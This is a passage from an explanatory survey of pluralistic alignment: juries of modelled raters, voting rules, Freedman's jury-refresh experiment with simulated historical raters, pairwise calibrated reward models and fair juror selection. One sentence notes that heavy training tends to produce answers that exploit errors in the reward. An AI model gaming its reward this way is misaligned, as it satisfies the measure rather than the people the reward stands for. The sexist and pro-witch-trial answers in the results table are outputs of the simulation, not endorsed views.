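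Pooled reward models reproduce the ranking given by Borda count, so they share its sensitivity to near-duplicate answers. Procaccia and colleagues therefore train the model with less weight on answers that resemble many others. In a test on one prompt, with AI-generated answers and AI raters, adding near-duplicates changed the standard model's rewards much more than the weighted model's.

A clone-independent voting rule may not protect against near-duplicates, because two paraphrases don't count as clones if any juror's reward model ranks another answer between them. A developer can reduce the problem by removing close paraphrases before the vote.

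### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

Freedman combines personalised reward models, a vote and a way to replace the jurors as values change:

1. **Fit the jurors.** Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared functions, as in LoRe.
2. **Vote on answers.** A language model generates varied candidate answers. Every juror ranks them by reward, a voting rule picks the winner, and the system returns it to the user.
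3. **Refresh the jury.** At intervals, new people answer a small selection of the original comparison questions. The developer keeps the shared functions fixed, fits weights for each newcomer, and adds them to the pool of jurors.

Refreshing the jury takes little compute because the language model and the shared functions don't need retraining. Freedman uses instant runoff as the main rule because language models tend to generate clusters of similar answers.

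To test the method, Freedman simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The shared functions were six moral concerns from a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose the average weights for each century by hand. Three-quarters of the 16th-century raters were traditionalists, with average weights of 1.2 on authority and purity and −1.0 on equality. The 20th-century raters were half traditionalists and half liberals. Of the 21st-century raters, 70% were progressives, with average weights of 1.2 on equality and −0.6 on purity.

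Claude Opus 5 wrote ten answers to each of three questions, and two other copies of the model scored how far each answer upheld or rejected the six concerns. One answer, which argued that heaven had set men over women, scored −2 for equality, 2 for authority, 1 each for proportionality, loyalty and purity, and 0 for care. With these scores, a typical 16th-century traditionalist gives it a reward of 7.2 and a typical 21st-century progressive gives it −3.6.

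Each jury had 30 members, who voted according to their fitted weights. The table shows the answers that won most often over 200 random draws of each jury.

| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, men rule by divine order | Give votes gradually to women who earned them in wartime | Yes, without conditions |
| Should marriage be lifelong, with the husband in charge? | Yes, he governs like a king | Yes, he earns it by providing for the family | No |
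| Should the state punish witchcraft? | Yes, it is the magistrate's duty | Yes, with the same reasoning | No |

All four rules picked the same answer in seven of these nine cases. In the other two, the 21st-century jury's verdicts on marriage and on witchcraft, every rule picked a "no" answer, but not all picked the same version.

The rule mattered more for a mixed jury with ten members from each century. On women's rights and on marriage, plurality and instant runoff chose the 16th-century jury's answer, while Borda and Copeland chose the 20th-century jury's. This split resembles the twelve-juror profile, where B is widely acceptable but has few first places. On witchcraft, all four rules chose the answer that the 16th- and 20th-century juries had both picked.

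The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the mixed jury's most frequent winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of draws, so a second jury of the same composition would probably have given a different answer. Jury learning deals with this by taking the median over many sampled juries, but a list of answers has no median. Since querying modelled jurors takes little compute, an operator could instead let everyone in the pool vote and weight the ballots to match the intended composition.

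All of these raters were simulated, and Freedman acknowledges that the single-century winners "largely follow by construction". The results are weak evidence about history. For example, the 20th-century jury voted to punish witchcraft, but its jurors have only moral priorities and no beliefs about whether witches exist. The experiment is mainly useful for showing that a jury's composition and voting rule can change the outcome.

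### How far a refreshed jury can fall behind

Freedman also derives a limit on how far the jury's values can differ from the population's. The result assumes that the developer recruits the same number of new jurors in each period and keeps only those from the last $\omega$ periods. Only the relative sizes of a juror's weights affect a ranking, so Freedman represents each person by the direction of their list of weights. The distance between the jury and the population is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one set of directions must move to match the other. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ per period, then

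$$\text{distance} \;\le\; \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

Estimation error is the average mistake in the jurors' fitted weights, and more comparisons per juror reduce it. Sampling error arises because a limited number of jurors can't represent everyone. The last term accounts for the jury's age. Jurors recruited $j$ periods ago can be out of date by up to $j\delta$, and averaging this bound over the window's $\omega$ periods gives $(\omega-1)\delta/2$. With $\delta = 0.02$, this term is 0.04 for a window of five periods and 0.10 for eleven.

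A longer window includes more jurors, which reduces sampling error, but their values are older on average. Sampling error also falls slowly. With six shared functions, it is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving it takes about 32 times as many.

The bound applies to values, and a small error in them can still reverse a close vote. In the twelve-juror profile, plurality would elect C instead of A if one of A's supporters switched to ranking C, B, A.

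It also leaves out any values that the shared functions can't represent, because Freedman defines a person's true direction as the best approximation the fixed functions allow. If people begin to care about privacy, which isn't one of the six concerns, the calculated distance could be close to zero even though the jury missed the change entirely.

The problem may be hard to notice if privacy correlates with an existing concern, such as care. Fitting would then give new jurors a larger weight on care, and the model would seem to predict their choices accurately until privacy and care conflicted. Reusing the original questions makes the problem easier to miss because they may not include such a conflict. A developer should ask newcomers some new questions, hold out some of their answers for testing, and compare the model's accuracy on those answers with its accuracy for earlier jurors. If accuracy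 is lower for newcomers and more comparisons per person don't help, the shared functions probably need retraining.

### Classifying, selecting and training

How much the voting rule matters depends on how the verdict is used. If a jury only decides whether a comment stays up or comes down, all four rules reduce to a majority vote, and the threshold for removing a comment matters more than the choice of rule. A mistake affects one comment, and a moderator can reverse it.

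When a jury chooses among several answers, the result depends on both the voting rule and the candidates, because the jury can only choose from the answers generated. This takes more computing power, since the system must generate every candidate and have each juror score it. But a change to the jury takes effect at the next question, without retraining the chatbot.

The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, drafts statements that a group might agree on and chooses among them by predicted votes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) calls this a simulated election, in which a reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, the system takes 16 drafts and keeps the winner under the Schulze rule. It does this four times, and then the real participants rank the four winners. This limits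 the harm from bad predictions, because participants make the final choice. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that, in a study of 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators. The study tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the voting contributed.

If the verdict is used as a training reward, the developer usually needs a number for each answer, not just a winner. Borda scores provide one, though they depend on which other answers are in the comparison. The developer could also have the jury vote on pairs of answers and train on the majority's choices, but this treats a 7–5 vote the same as a unanimous one. Heavy training also tends to produce answers that exploit errors in the reward, and a varied jury protects against this only if its members don't share the same errors. After training,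 the chatbot keeps that jury's values until someone retrains it, even if the jury changes.

A developer can also apply the jury's composition to human judgments before training. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The first is to train only on judgments from a panel that meets demographic quotas. The second is to keep all the raters and weight each by the chance that the same selection procedure would have put them on the panel.

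### Rewards that match the population's split

All the juries so far need to know which rater made each judgment. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, build a set of reward models without this information. They call the set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of its votes for each answer equals the share of people who prefer it. If model $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, its share for $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

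$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x, y_1) > r_j(x, y_2)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 63% of people prefer $y_1$, models with 63% of the total weight should score it higher.

A small set of models can come close to perfect calibration. If each of $k$ equally weighted models copied the preferences of a randomly chosen person, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 models, that limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical miss of 10 percentage points. This proves that a small set exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single prompt, so there is probably no fast general method.

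In practice, the method trains one model at a time. The first learns to predict the share of raters who prefer each answer, and each later model learns from the errors that remain. The method readjusts all the weights after adding each model. The experiments used MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models stand in for raters.

On all four, a set of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model that casts all its votes for one answer. Improvement tapered off at about six models. The single-model baseline is easy to beat, because it is always wrong by at least 0.37 on a 63–37 split. A single Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares could also predict 63%. The advantage of the set is that each model ranks answers consistently from one point of view, so a developer can train a separate chatbot on each. The system can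 then show users several answers, let them pick a chatbot, or choose one at random in proportion to the weights.

However, matching every pair doesn't guarantee the right first choices. The following twelve jurors produce exactly the same pairwise splits as the original twelve.

| Jurors | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |
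| 2 | C | B | A |

Five jurors still prefer A to B, five prefer A to C, and eight prefer B to C, but B now also wins under plurality and instant runoff. A pairwise calibrated set is therefore safe to use for Borda or Copeland votes, which depend only on pairwise splits, but not for plurality or instant runoff. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that learning people's first choices from larger sets of answers would require richer data, such as rankings.

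They also show that a developer can remove members that disagree with the population unusually often while limiting the loss of calibration. But disagreeing with most people doesn't make a view harmful, so removing these members could exclude a legitimate minority. Since the members don't correspond to known people or groups, nobody can reserve seats for women or check a member's vote against a real person's judgments.

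### Who may fix the composition

Who should choose the jurors depends on why their judgments count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Under extension, raters apply the designer's own views to cases the designer has no time to judge. Under evidence, they help the designer find out a fact or what a community believes. Under authority, their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designer thinks it is wrong.

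| Reading | Who should hold the seats | An example from Coyne |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designer would | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | The best-informed people | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? |
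| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should a chatbot take a side in a political controversy? |

Under extension, the designer can choose the jurors, replace those who disagree and overrule the verdict, but under authority any of these would defeat the purpose. Coyne argues that jurors gain authority only if they are representative and the organisation accepts that their decisions carry weight. A verdict can be both evidence and authoritative. In court, people respect a jury's verdict partly because it tends to be right and partly because the jurors were randomly selected.

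Coyne classifies jury learning as authority because its users decide whose judgments determine the outcome. However, a forum might give women eight of twelve seats because they receive most of the abuse. The better justification for this unrepresentative jury is that women know more about the harm, which is an argument from evidence. If the operator picks jurors who are likely to agree with its policy, that is extension. Presenting their verdict as the community's decision would then be what Coyne calls misattribution, which can make the operator appear less responsible than it is.

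Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that each group's weight should itself be decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone must then decide who sits on the council. Random selection from the affected population is a reasonable starting point because it doesn't require agreement on which groups matter.

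### Proportional seats

Random selection gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen, but a small jury can still be unrepresentative. If a group makes up 25% of a large population, a random jury of twelve has about a 16% chance of including at most one of its members. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (Ebadian and Micha, 2024) presents a selection method that keeps everyone's chance equal while limiting how under-represented any group of similar people can be. The method doesn't require naming the groups in advance, but it does require a measure of how similar two people are. For modelled jurors, this could be how often their predicted judgments agree.

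When two sides disagree about who should serve, both could take part in the selection. Takatsuji (2026), in *Selecting Proportional Juries*, studies this problem for American courts. If a jury has $|J|$ seats and the available panel has $|P|$ people, a group of $|S|$ panelists should get at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{|J|}{|P|}\,|S| \right\rfloor$$

seats, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 panelists, ten seats and a group of 30, that is three seats.

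The usual American procedure, in which each side strikes jurors it doesn't want, can't guarantee this. If each side has 45 strikes, one can remove all 30 members of the group. Letting each side pick five jurors can instead over-represent the group, since one side could give all five of its seats to the group of 30, leaving the other 70 people with five seats instead of seven.

Takatsuji proves that a suitable mixture of picks and strikes lets both sides guarantee proportional seats. In this example, each side should get about nine strikes for every pick the other side makes, and must always be fewer than ten strikes away from that ratio. A platform and an organisation representing its users could select a virtual jury this way. The guarantee is only relative to the available panel, so it wouldn't help people missing from the rating data. There are also impossibility results for extending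 it to more than two sides.

Some groups are too small for a seat on every jury. A group with 4% of the population is entitled to about half a seat out of twelve. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) studies how to represent such groups over a series of panels while keeping each panel proportional for larger groups. If an operator regularly redraws a virtual jury, the group could have one seat on about every second jury.

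A fair share of seats doesn't guarantee influence over the result. A group with three of twelve seats can lose every vote if the other nine jurors always vote together. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people who lose on one issue have a chance to win on others. An operator can check whether each group has that chance by counting how often its preferred answer wins over several hundred decisions. If one group almost always loses, the operator could use a rule that respects the proportional veto core, or sometimes choose a juror at random and return that juror's favourite answer.
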